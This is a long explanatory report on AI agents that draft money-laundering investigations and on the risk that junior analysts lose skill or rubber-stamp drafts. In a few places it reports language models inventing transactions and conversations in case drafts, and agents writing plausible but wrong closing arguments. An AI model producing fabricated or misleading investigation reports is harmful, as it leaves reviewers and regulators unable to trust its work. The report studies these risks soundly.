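# Erosion of investigator skill when AI agents draft financial crime investigations

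## How a money laundering investigation is done, and what the agent now writes

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. According to *Money Laundering Governance*, a guide from the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, the usual methods include turning the money into a house, shares or a company, and moving it to other people or out of the country.

Governments require banks to watch for money laundering and report suspected cases to the authorities. In the United States, the bank sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. About 12,000 American institutions filed 2.75 million of these reports in 2019, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). Until recently, people did most of the investigating and writing for them.

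Banks have begun to give much of that work to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps. The agent gathers the evidence and writes the first draft, and a junior analyst who would once have built the case reads the draft and approves or corrects it. This can save a lot of time, but the analyst may never learn to build a case, and the approval may be a less reliable check than it appears.

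### From alert to report

The work starts with a monitoring system, which compares transactions with fixed rules or with a customer's past behaviour and issues an alert when something stands out. In an invented example, a phone repair shop normally deposits about $2,000 in cash a week. In March it makes nine cash deposits of between $8,500 and $9,800, then wires most of the money abroad. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who split up their cash to avoid that report often stay just under that amount, according to the US banking regulators' examination manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The bank has a rule for this pattern, so the shop's deposits trigger an alert.

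A junior analyst, often called level 1, opens the alert and decides whether it is a false positive. The FFIEC points out that a house sale, an inheritance or a gift can trigger an alert. The shop's owner might have started selling second-hand phones. If an explanation like that holds up, the analyst closes the alert.

If it doesn't, the alert becomes a case, and someone still has to find out who owns the shop, what the owner told the bank when opening the account, whether the shop has set off alerts before, and who received the wires. Investigators piece this together from spreadsheets, case management screens and outside research services, as Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues describe in *Co-Investigator AI* (2025). In a small bank, one employee may do all of it. A large bank splits the stages between departments and passes difficult cases to a senior investigator, at level 2 or above.

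The case then goes to whoever has the authority to decide. In the US that may be one person or a committee. In the UK it is the responsibility of the money laundering reporting officer (MLRO). The post has existed in financial services for 30 years, according to *The Role of the Money Laundering Reporting Officer*, and ICAEW's *The MLRO* (2025) says it carries "specific and personal responsibilities". The legal test is suspicion, so the bank does not have to confirm the underlying crime. The regulators at FFIEC call the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tell examiners to focus on the bank's process, using individual decisions mainly to test it. A poor decision to close a case can therefore go unnoticed outside the bank for years.

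Closing a case is also more common than filing a SAR. FinCEN assumes that 42% of cases lead to a SAR, based on a 2018 survey of 13 banks. Either way, someone writes a case narrative explaining what the investigation found, what it means and what the bank decided. In a SAR, the narrative has to explain who did what, when, where and how. In 83% of SARs filed in 2019, it fitted on a page. The bank has 30 days to file after its review finds grounds for suspicion, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

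Estimates of the time each SAR takes vary widely, partly because they cover different stages. FinCEN's figures work out at 1.98 hours per SAR. Trade associations quoted in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* objected that this "substantially underestimates" the work, and Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives a survey figure of 21.41 hours. FinCEN left out reviewing alerts and building cases because it lacked the data. Junior analysts spend their days on those stages, so the official estimate omits most of the work they learn from.

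### The route from junior analyst to reporting officer

FinTech Global's *How AI is reshaping financial crime compliance work* describes the traditional investigation team as a pyramid, summarising the views of WorkFusion, a company that sells compliance agents. A large pool of level 1 analysts forms the base and supplies future investigators. A smaller group of level 2 investigators sits above them, with a few senior experts at the top.

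Guides for job seekers give approximate timetables for promotion. In the UK, KYC Lookup lists the steps as analyst, senior analyst, manager, deputy MLRO and MLRO, with senior leadership possible after five to ten years. For the US, *Anti-Money Laundering Analyst* estimates that analysts with a professional certificate can become senior investigators in three to five years. It allows seven to ten years to become a Bank Secrecy Act officer, the nearest US equivalent of the MLRO, at a smaller institution. On that timetable, an analyst who started in 2026 would be overseeing suspicion reports around 2033 to 2036, and a gap in their training could stay hidden until then.

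Nobody seems to have measured what analysts learned in their junior years, so it has to be inferred from the tasks they did. An analyst with an empty case file must choose which records to pull, and finds out later which of them mattered. Reviewing hundreds of harmless alerts gives the analyst a sense of what a repair shop's account looks like in an ordinary month. Writing the narrative forces the analyst to commit to an explanation, and a senior colleague who sends it back with questions shows where the explanation is weak. The inference is fairly safe, since the work offered few other ways to learn the job.

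### How a drafting agent works

Co-Investigator AI is a good example because Naik and colleagues, who built it, published its design in some detail. It is a group of small agents, each with its own job.

Suppose the phone repair shop's case goes into the system. Software first turns the transaction records and customer details into structured summaries. A privacy layer then masks names and other sensitive details before the data reaches an outside language model. Next, the system looks for a typology, a known pattern of laundering. One tool pulls out red flags, and statistical models weigh these against past data to rank the likely crime types and give each a confidence score. For the shop, the list might begin with structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

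A planning agent uses the ranking to decide which specialist agents to start. One measures how often and how fast payments move, another checks the countries involved, and others look at the wording of payment notes or at logins and payments from unexpected places. A separate agent searches news reports, sanctions lists and regulators' advisories. A narrative agent then combines the results into a draft that sets out the reasoning step by step, and the privacy layer restores the real names.

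A validation agent checks the draft as soon as it is written. It compares amounts, dates, places and identities with the original data, tests whether the text is coherent and covers what regulators require, and flags any mismatch for the investigator. It should be good at finding wrong figures but is probably worse at spotting a mistaken explanation of the case, because it also checks the draft against the specialist agents' findings. If none of those agents looked into the shop's landlord, a draft that leaves out the landlord will still match their findings.

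Naik and colleagues reject what they call an "approve-and-go" approach. They intend the investigator to edit the draft, and the system records the edits and uses them in later drafts. The designers do want human judgment, but they bring it in after the software has selected the records, named the likely crime and written the argument.

Other designs leave more of the work to the investigator. A 2025 discussion paper from the consulting firm EY, *How agentic AI can improve anti-money laundering investigations*, presents a system in which the agent summarises the case history but the investigator explores the transactions through a chat window. The investigator still has to think of the questions, such as which counterparties the customer deals with, and in the sample screen also supplies the reason for filing. Software then turns the material into a standard narrative.

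Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of a SAR take 25 to 315 minutes by hand, and add that investigators often spend several hours on one narrative. They asked six experienced investigators at a financial technology company to rate the system's drafts. The six rated completeness 3.52 out of 5, which they convert to "70% complete", and efficiency 3.06 out of 5, which they convert to a time saving of about 61%. The 61% comes from these ratings, not from timing anyone at work. EY says the system it sells saves more than two hours per case, or over half the time.

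Naik and colleagues also found that when they fed case data directly to general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, the models invented transactions and conversations, and correcting the drafts took long enough to cancel the time saved. Today's models are much better, although Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that the best of 14 models had a pass rate of 43% on laundering investigations. Even as models improve, checking their drafts still takes time. If a bank announces a large time saving, its drafts may be excellent or its reviewers may no longer be checking them properly, and the size of the saving doesn't show which.

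Banks and vendors nevertheless report time savings. First National Bank of Omaha uses two agents from the software company Nasdaq Verafin. According to the vendor's case study, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, they halved the time staff spend on sanctions alerts and on enhanced due diligence, the extra checks a bank makes on riskier customers. The bank also credits agents with halving research time on fraud and money laundering alerts, as Crosman reported in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026).

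A wider rollout may follow. In May 2026 FIS (2026), which supplies software to thousands of financial institutions, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent that it is building with the AI company Anthropic. The agent is meant to assemble the evidence as soon as a case opens and compare it with known typologies, while an Anthropic executive said that "every decision stays with the investigator". At the time, BMO and Amalgamated Bank were still developing it with FIS, which planned a general release in the second half of 2026. FIS promises to cut investigations to minutes, from "days" in one passage and from "hours" in another, so the promise is best read as an ambition.

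### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

An analyst can approve a bad draft for different reasons, and a manager who misidentifies the reason will apply the wrong remedy.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An investigator who traced payments by hand for ten years, but has read agents' summaries instead for the last three, may struggle to trace payments when the system is down.

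Never-skilling means never acquiring a skill because a machine did the work the person would have learned it from. A graduate who joined in 2026 and has only approved drafts may reach level 2 without having built a case from an empty file.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. For example, an investigator who could thoroughly check the draft about the repair shop in twenty minutes approves it in two because the last fifty drafts were fine.

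Having investigators work without the AI's draft helps to distinguish automation bias, deskilling and never-skilling. Someone whose only problem is automation bias will still investigate well alone. A deskilled investigator will do worse than before, while a never-skilled analyst has no earlier record for comparison. The problems can also make each other worse, since a person who never learned to investigate is less able to challenge a draft that sounds certain.

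The two questions are whether beginners still learn to investigate when an agent writes the first draft, and whether reviewers catch the drafts that are wrong. The answers can differ. A bank's beginners might learn very little for several years while seniors who trained before agents wrote the drafts still catch the errors. Or a team of capable investigators might have stopped checking the drafts. No published study appears to have measured skill loss among money laundering investigators, so much of the evidence comes from other professions and applies to this one only by inference.

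### What the industry expects

Companies that sell agents mostly expect staff to move on to harder and better work. FIS writes of investigators "freed to direct their expertise toward the cases that matter most", and EY similarly promises that compliance officers will be able to focus on complex cases. In *AML Workforce Transformation*, McLaughlin (2026), who directs financial crime products at the compliance software company Fenergo, thinks regulators will expect firms to redeploy people into higher-value roles. This is plausible for investigators who already have some expertise, but it is less clear how someone in the first month of the job would benefit.

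One seller, SymphonyAI, does address beginners. In *How AI agents reduce AML investigation time*, it describes an agent that cuts a 17-minute database search to about five minutes and presents the patterns in plain language. The company argues that this gives junior investigators guidance that would otherwise need "significant senior oversight". If that is right, the agent could help teach juniors, but it could equally remove the conversations with senior colleagues in which they used to learn.

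The worried view comes largely from firms that sell advice and training. The consultancy Deloitte warns in *AI Workforce Transformation* that human oversight can become "ceremonial" as reviewers defer to a system that is usually right, and worries about the junior roles "where future leaders learn their trade". It gives the example of an invented bank that installs an agent to sort alerts and cuts its experienced investigators. Eighteen months later, the agent flags a complicated cross-border case with low confidence, the remaining juniors don't escalate it, and the bank misses a SAR. The example doesn't show how often this happens. The bank also fails mainly because it let its experts go, which using an agent makes tempting but doesn't require. Deloitte concedes that the long-term effect on junior roles is still unclear.

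Lepaya, a training company, likewise warns that automation could "fracture talent pipelines", and recommends redesigning junior jobs around learning and mentorship. Karataev (2026) argues in an opinion article, *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, that success increasingly depends on skill in recognising when machine-generated intelligence should not be trusted.

Commercial interest doesn't neatly divide the two camps. WorkFusion sells agents, yet it says the traditional entry-level pipeline "is gone" and that banks can no longer rely on junior analysts to become investigators. It treats this as a reason to hire differently, and its list of people to hire includes specialists for complex cases that require judgment. If the old pyramid worked as FinTech Global describes it, many of the people who could fill those roles today learned the job by clearing alerts at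 level 1.

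## Listing the judgments a case needs, and who now makes them

The skill analysts learn at level 1 is usually called judgment, a term too vague to train or test anyone by. Splitting it into six parts makes it easier to see what an analyst still practises once an agent writes the draft: framing rival explanations, choosing what evidence to seek, noticing what is missing, weighing an innocent explanation, deciding whether the case reaches the threshold of suspicion, and writing reasons that will withstand later scrutiny. The parts overlap, and another investigator might divide the work differently.

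### An invented importer, investigated by hand

In this invented case, a small British company imports garden furniture. When it opened its account, the owner told the bank to expect about £40,000 a month, or roughly £55,000 over six weeks. In the six weeks from 1 March it receives £310,000 from 14 individuals, an average of about £22,000 each. They have no visible connection to the company or to each other. The company sends most of the money to a freight company abroad that it has never paid before. The file contains two invoices from that freight company, dated 10 and 24 February.

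An analyst working by hand starts by asking what could have produced this pattern. Spring might be the busy season. The owner might have borrowed from friends and relatives to buy stock. Or the company might be passing other people's money abroad, using the furniture business as cover. An analyst who thinks only of the busy season will look for signs of it, and will probably find some.

The analyst uses the rival explanations to decide what evidence to seek, because the most useful records are those that would look different depending on which explanation is true. If the trade is seasonal, last year's statements should show a similar rise. If relatives lent the money, they should have some traceable link to the owner. Invoices are much less useful, since a launderer can fake the same ones an honest importer would have.

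A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that one in ten companies with this pattern is laundering money, and that 95% of the honest ones and 90% of the launderers can produce invoices. Seeing the invoices lowers the chance of laundering from 10% to 9.5%, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that 90% of the honest companies can produce a customs declaration for the goods, but only 20% of the launderers can. If the importer can't produce one, the chance of laundering rises to about 47%. Nobody knows the true percentages, and investigators don't do this arithmetic on real cases, but a good investigator can sense which records are worth requesting.

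Noticing what is missing is harder, because nothing in a file points to a record that isn't there. Someone who has read many importers' accounts expects payments to a manufacturer, customs duty and perhaps warehouse costs. This account shows only freight payments. The file also has nothing on who the freight company is, so the analyst looks it up in its home country's company register and finds that it was incorporated on 9 March, about four weeks after it sent its first invoice.

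This could have an innocent explanation, though it looks damning. The freight company's owner might have traded for years as an individual and incorporated only in March, or a clerk might have reissued old invoices on the new letterhead. The analyst has to work out what evidence would confirm such an explanation, such as a contract under the earlier name, and how much of the case it would explain. Even a full explanation of the dates wouldn't show why 14 strangers each paid £22,000 to a company that sells garden furniture.

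At some point the analyst has to stop investigating and decide whether the unexplained facts amount to suspicion, perhaps before the freight company has answered any questions. The standard for suspicion has to lie somewhere between reporting every oddity, which floods the authorities with useless reports, and waiting for certainty, which leaves almost nothing to report.

Then the analyst writes down the reasons. "Seasonal trade, invoices seen" is enough to close the case that day, but it will look inadequate to an examiner two years later. A better note lists the explanations the analyst considered, the records used to decide between them, and whatever the analyst couldn't find out. Writing the reasons down also tests the decision, because an analyst who can't explain why the 14 payments are harmless may realise that they aren't.

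### What a reader of the draft sees

Now suppose an agent handles the same case. It writes in its draft that demand for garden furniture peaks in spring, cites the two invoices as proof of seasonal trade, and recommends closing the case. It gives the invoice dates correctly but doesn't mention when the freight company was formed.

A reviewer who checks the draft line by line against the records will find every date and amount correct. A validation agent like the one in Co-Investigator AI would probably pass it too. The mistake is in the step from the invoices to the conclusion, and four questions would help to expose it:

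- Did the freight company exist when it issued the invoices?
- Did the account show a similar rise last spring?
- Who are the 14 people, and what did they buy?
- Who made the furniture, and how did the importer pay them?

The first question leads straight to the incorporation date. The others test whether there was any seasonal trade at all.

A reviewer reading the draft can easily miss all four. The draft already offers an explanation, so the reviewer will naturally check whether the evidence fits it, and the invoices do. Someone building the case has to write down who received the money, and so has a reason to open the company register. The reviewer has less reason to, because the draft already says that the recipient is a freight company. A reviewer who has never built an importer's case may also not know that the payments should include some to a manufacturer. These are inferences from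 how building a case differs from reviewing one. Nobody appears to have measured how often investigators miss such gaps in an agent's draft.

An investigator working by hand can miss this too. A tired junior with forty alerts to clear might glance at the two invoices and close the case. Software can compare an invoice date with an incorporation date instantly, and a bank that has been fooled this way once can have its agent run that check on every case. The agent could well become better than people at finding the kinds of gaps somebody has already thought of. A strong model will probably raise some new ones too, and the human check matters for those it misses.

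### Who makes each judgment

Analysts can edit a draft by going back to the evidence, asking for more and changing the text, as Naik and colleagues intend. They can also read and approve it without editing it. The table compares both approaches with manual work. It shows the likely division of labour, inferred from how drafting agents work, and individual banks may divide the work differently.

| Judgment | Manual work | Edited draft | Approved draft |
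|---|---|---|---|
| Framing rival explanations | Analyst | Agent proposes one or more; analyst may add others | Agent |
| Choosing what evidence to seek | Analyst | Agent chooses first; analyst asks for more | Agent |
| Noticing what is missing | Analyst, then a senior colleague | Analyst, if they look beyond the draft | Agent, where it has a suitable check; otherwise nobody |
| Weighing an innocent explanation | Analyst | Agent argues for it; analyst tests it | Agent |
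| Deciding whether the threshold is met | Analyst recommends; reporting officer decides on escalated cases | Analyst accepts or changes the agent's recommendation; reporting officer decides on escalated cases | Analyst agrees with the agent; reporting officer decides on escalated cases |
| Writing the reasons | Analyst | Agent writes; analyst rewrites where needed | Agent |

The person who approves a draft still makes a decision, formally the most important one. But if the importer's file contains only evidence of a busy spring, agreeing to close the case is sensible.

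The main concern is cases that are wrongly closed. When the junior analyst approves the draft closing the importer's case, the reporting officer never sees it. Senior investigators mostly see cases that somebody has already found suspicious, so they have little chance to apply their better judgment to a case that a junior has wrongly closed.

Editing a draft can keep most of the six judgments in human hands, but only if the analyst uses those judgments in making the edits. Fixing a typing error and a wrong total uses none of them, so a bank that counts edits as proof of careful review may be counting the wrong thing. Whether a beginner could learn these judgments by reading finished drafts is a separate question, but someone who only approves drafts gets little practice in making them.

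### What the law requires of people

In the UK, the duty to report falls on individuals. Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people who work in the regulated sector, which includes banks, commit an offence if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to, and don't report it as soon as practicable. Employees normally report to the bank's nominated officer, usually the MLRO. If the nominated officer also knows or suspects, or has reasonable grounds to, section 331 requires them to pass the report to the National Crime Agency. Failing to report under either section carries up to five years in prison.

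The Court of Appeal held in *R v Da Silva* (2006) that a person who suspects something must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A "vague feeling of unease" is not enough, but the suspicion needn't rest on firm evidence. The case concerned an older statute, but the court applied the same meaning to the 2002 Act later that year.

An analyst who found the freight company's incorporation date and couldn't explain it would probably meet this test. An analyst who read only the draft might suspect nothing. But section 330 also covers people who had reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the register entry was somewhere in the case file, a prosecutor could argue that the analyst had those grounds and approved the draft anyway. It is unclear how a court would treat a record that the agent collected and the analyst never opened.

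Employees who neither knew of nor suspected money laundering have a defence under section 330 if their employer didn't give them the training that the government specifies. An MLRO who signs off on poor training for juniors may therefore be protecting them from liability. Section 331 contains no such defence for the nominated officer.

The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a bank to appoint a nominated officer, who must consider each internal report in the light of other relevant information the bank holds. The bank must also train relevant employees regularly to recognise and deal with transactions that may involve money laundering, and keep a written record of the training. Where the size and nature of its business make it appropriate, the bank must assess employees' skills, knowledge and expertise before appointing them and while they are in the job. HM Treasury published draft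 amendments to the Regulations in September 2025, so a UK bank should check the current text.

In the United States, the bank has the duty to report. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, sets out the legal test. A bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve the proceeds of crime or that someone designed them to evade reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is out of character for the customer, if it "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. The importer's case is close to this last description, because the invoices provide a possible explanation and the bank has to examine the facts to find out whether it is reasonable.

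American banks must also designate at least one person to coordinate and monitor day-to-day compliance, provide ongoing training for appropriate staff, and arrange independent testing. These duties may change, because FinCEN proposed revising the rules for banks' anti-money laundering programmes on 7 April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026).

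The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624 applies to banks from 10 July 2027. It requires a sufficiently senior compliance officer, who is responsible for reporting suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit. Banks must also provide training and assess the skills, knowledge and expertise of staff who take part in compliance work. Unlike the British and American rules described above, the regulation deals with AI directly. Article 76 lets banks use decisions that come from AI systems, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to start, refuse or continue a relationship with a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how closely the bank checks the customer. Closing a suspicious case isn't on that list, so a bank that promises human review of every closure is probably going beyond what Article 76 requires.

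All these laws require training, and the British and European ones also require some assessment of skill. None requires analysts to be able to investigate without the agent. A bank could run a course every year, keep the attendance records and formally comply even if its junior analysts never build a case. Anyone judging the bank's competence would need to see how well its analysts can investigate a case from scratch.

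### The Bank of America order

In October 2026 American regulators penalised Bank of America for failures that ran from at least January 2018 to July 2025. FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion. Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* explains that this includes $750 million from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The reported findings concern transaction monitoring, staffing and training, not agents that draft investigations, but they show what regulators object to when a large bank has weak investigations and a poor monitoring system.

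According to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), the bank admitted that it had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time and that it had broken the law wilfully. FinCEN notes that "wilfully" in this kind of civil case can mean with reckless disregard, and doesn't require an improper motive.

According to Akiva's account of the findings, key compliance staff lacked adequate training, and the bank left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods. It was also slow to respond to concerns about customers who received payments from unknown third parties, some with possible links to drug money. The importer's 14 payers are a similar warning sign. Brown (2026) reports in *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations* that officials said the bank had put revenue first while limiting resources for compliance.

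The OCC had already warned the bank in a December 2024 order, which listed investigation, staffing, training and the bank's designated compliance officer among the areas with unsafe or unsound practices. Akiva writes that more than a year later, the bank was still failing to escalate some suspicious transactions for investigation.

The monitoring system failed at an earlier stage. The 2024 order, quoted in Vixio's *Latest Payments News*, described a "systemic failure" to set suitable thresholds for turning alerts into cases. An investigator, however skilled, cannot judge an alert that never becomes a case. Instead, the bank depended largely on outsiders to point out suspicious transactions, such as police who made inquiries or other institutions that sent warnings.

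Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* treats the penalty as a warning to banks that lack "empowered in-house investigators" and proper oversight of their monitoring technology. The findings support that warning but don't show that the technology made anyone less skilled. A bank that underfunds and undertrains its investigators will have weak ones whatever software it uses.

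Bank of America says that it has invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime. *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work* (Azhar, Basil and Schroeder, 2026) reports the chief executive as saying that 1,000 people had moved from other units to fix the problems and create efficiencies. Headcount is a poor measure of whether people can investigate. The bank also has to hire an outside party to review past transactions and report what the bank missed. Someone will have to judge those transactions from the original records, which is the skill a team loses if it only approves drafts.

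A 2018 order against UBS Financial Services found that the firm had hired and kept too few compliance staff, which caused backlogs and left it unable to investigate and report on time, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. A bank in that position has an obvious reason to buy an AI agent, but it may also have the fewest people to spare to check what the agent writes.

A closer parallel to the importer's case is a much smaller bank, Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, which used an automated system to sort its alerts. In May 2026 the OCC announced an order against the bank. It found that faults in the system's logic, data and methodology led the system to close alerts that should have gone on for further review, and that the system closed "a very high percentage" of all the alerts it received. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) notes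 that the regulator also criticised the bank's compliance staffing. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. In that case the software closed alerts by itself. If junior analysts approve an agent's closures without looking into them, a bank misses the same kind of case, and its records will show that a person reviewed each one.

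## Judging whether approving drafts teaches a beginner

A junior analyst who approves agents' drafts all day reads far more finished investigations than juniors used to. There seems to be no direct study of what this teaches them, so the evidence comes from classic psychology experiments, studies of people who learned other work with an AI's help, and a trial with patent lawyers, whose work is fairly close to an investigator's.

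### The case for learning from drafts

The best argument that drafts can teach beginners comes from a study of algebra lessons. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper had two groups of school students practise rearranging equations. One group solved every problem. The other group got the problems in pairs. The first problem in each pair was a worked example that showed every step of the solution, and the students solved only the second. The group with worked examples spent much less time practising, and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Sweller's explanation is that beginners searching for the next step have little attention left to notice the general method.

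A new analyst starting with an empty file is in much the same position. In their first month, they might spend a morning on the wrong records for the garden furniture importer and learn only that those records didn't help. A good draft would show them what a finished investigation looks like.

Reviewers also see more cases. Suppose an analyst working by hand finishes four cases a day, or 880 in a year of 220 working days, while a reviewer finishes 20 a day, or 4,400 a year. If one case in 200 involves false invoices, the analyst sees about four such cases a year and the reviewer sees 22.

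People can learn from examples written by an AI. In experiments reported in *Coach not crutch* (2025), people practised writing job application letters, some with an AI tool and some alone. A day later, with no tool, those who had practised with the AI wrote better letters, even though they had put in less effort. People who had only seen an AI-written letter, and could not edit it, did about as well as those who had used the tool.

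Sweller's students, though, had to solve a similar problem after reading a solution, while an analyst who approves a draft moves on to the next one. Sweller's examples were also correct, but an AI draft may not be. An analyst who approves the importer's draft learns the false lesson that two invoices are good evidence of seasonal trade, and may apply it to later cases. A finished draft also seldom shows the searches that led nowhere, so it is a poor guide to choosing what to look for.

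Worked examples also stop helping as people improve. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and two colleagues taught trade apprentices to program industrial control circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. As they gained experience, this advantage disappeared and then reversed, probably because they were reading through steps they already knew. If investigators learn the same way, drafts would be most useful to an analyst in the first weeks and much less so by the second year.

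### Why people remember what they work out

In 1978 Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave students pairs of words with related meanings, such as "rapid" and "fast". Some students read both words. Others saw only "rapid" and the letter "f", and had to supply the second word. The students later remembered the words they had produced better than the words they had read. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and it appeared even though supplying "fast" takes almost no effort.

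Recalling something also strengthens the memory of it. This is called the testing effect. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke gave the best-known modern demonstration in 2006. Their students read a short passage, then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more, 81% against 75%. A week later, the rereaders recalled 42%, against 56% for those who had tested themselves. In a second experiment, students who had only reread the passage were more confident that they would remember it.

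That last result should worry a manager who relies on junior analysts to say whether they are learning. Reading a clear draft feels like understanding, so an analyst may sincerely report having learned a lot even when they haven't.

These experiments measured memory for words and short passages. An investigator's judgment involves more than memory, but some of it depends on recall. The reviewer of the importer's case, for example, has to remember without a prompt that an importer normally pays a manufacturer. A fairly modest inference from the experiments is that an analyst who has had to work out what an importer's account should contain is more likely to remember this than one who has read it in a draft.

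### Whether investigators find out if they were right

Practice builds good judgment only if the work lets people learn from it. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe when this happens. They started from opposite views of intuition. Klein admired the fire commanders he studied, who could sense that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and found that his confident forecasts were almost worthless. They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The work must contain cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the professional must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

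Money laundering investigations partly meet the condition about cues. Cash deposits just under $10,000 are a stable sign because the law fixes the reporting threshold. Other signs are less stable than the cues firefighters learn from, because launderers change their methods when banks detect them.

Analysts get much worse feedback. A 2019 report on information sharing between agencies and banks, by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had a title ending "Metrics and Feedback Not Regularly Provided". The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks and reported in 2018 that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their SARs. At that rate, an analyst who contributed to 50 SARs would hear about two of them, and a follow-up question doesn't reveal whether the customer was guilty. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires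 FinCEN, as far as practicable, to give banks periodic summaries of which reports proved useful, but a summary for a whole bank won't teach an analyst much about a particular decision.

Closed cases are worse still, because by the time a wrong closure comes to light, if it ever does, the analyst may have left.

This weakens the case for the old apprenticeship as well as the new one, because juniors who built cases by hand also rarely found out whether they were right. Much of what they learned may have been what their senior colleagues would accept. That is useful only if the seniors were good judges, and the seniors had learned the same way.

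Manual work did provide another kind of feedback, from within the case. An analyst who guesses that the importer's trade is seasonal can open last year's statements and find out within minutes whether that spring was busy too. The answer won't settle whether anyone laundered money, but it can show the analyst that a guess about the account was wrong. Building a case involves many of these small corrections. When an agent writes the draft, it has already checked the statements and reported the result, so the analyst never makes the guess.

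### Experiments that take the AI away

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out what they have learned, but most studies of AI at work measure what people produce while using it.

In a 2026 randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task with an unfamiliar set of programming tools (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, Scientific American). All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was particularly wide on questions about finding errors in code, and finding errors is roughly what a bank wants its reviewers to do with a draft. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

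How much the engineers learned seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using it, three of which preserved learning. Some engineers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, some asked for explanations along with the code, and a few let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Engineers who handed over the writing or the debugging scored far lower. An investigator who reviews drafts diligently would resemble the few who questioned the AI about code it had written. But only a handful of engineers followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so those who learned more may simply have been more curious.

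Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in larger experiments, which tested 1,222 people in total on mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. By Fan's account, the AI raised scores while it was available, but once it was removed, the people who had used it did worse than those who had never had it. The difference was about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to roughly the 34th percentile. It was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. They also became less persistent, which matters in investigations because the useful record may be the tenth one an analyst opens.

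Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied 124 people solving logic puzzles in which they used five rules to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for up to eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could spend a small number of points to reveal an object's position, and then alone again. People who never had help improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute between the solo rounds. Those who had the low-point option improved by 1.32, though the statistical evidence for this gap was weak. In the last round they were as accurate as the others but took about a fifth longer.

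Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on a puzzle people spent working before asking for help. Those who worked longer on their own gained more skill, but the number of requests was not clearly related to skill gains after the researchers controlled for this effort and initial ability. Help may therefore do less harm after a real attempt. However, the researchers didn't assign people to work alone for longer, and the "AI" was a button that gave perfectly accurate help without explanations.

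Wu and colleagues used people's scores from the middle round to predict how well they would do alone. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't. A manager who judges junior analysts by files they prepared with an agent is likewise likely to overestimate how well they would work alone.

Advice may also stop people admitting that they don't know. Analysts need to be able to admit this, because cases are often escalated when an analyst says "I can't explain these payments." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this effect in five experiments. In the fourth, half of the 879 participants automatically saw advice beside every question, which a language model had written in advance. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that participants suspended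 judgment 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Across the conditions that didn't reward accuracy, participants with advice were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with about 30.

Marcoccia and colleagues had chosen questions on which the model was almost always wrong, so the experiment exaggerates what would happen with a good agent. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to suspend judgment, but they were still far less willing than people without AI. It isn't clear how people behave when the advice is usually right. Catrinescu argues that deferring in that case makes sense for each decision but removes the practice through which people become experts. Dell'Acqua's (2022) field experiment lends this some support. According to Yao's summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On*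 (2026), recruiters who got a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

Other experiments found the opposite. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who'd had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they no longer had it.

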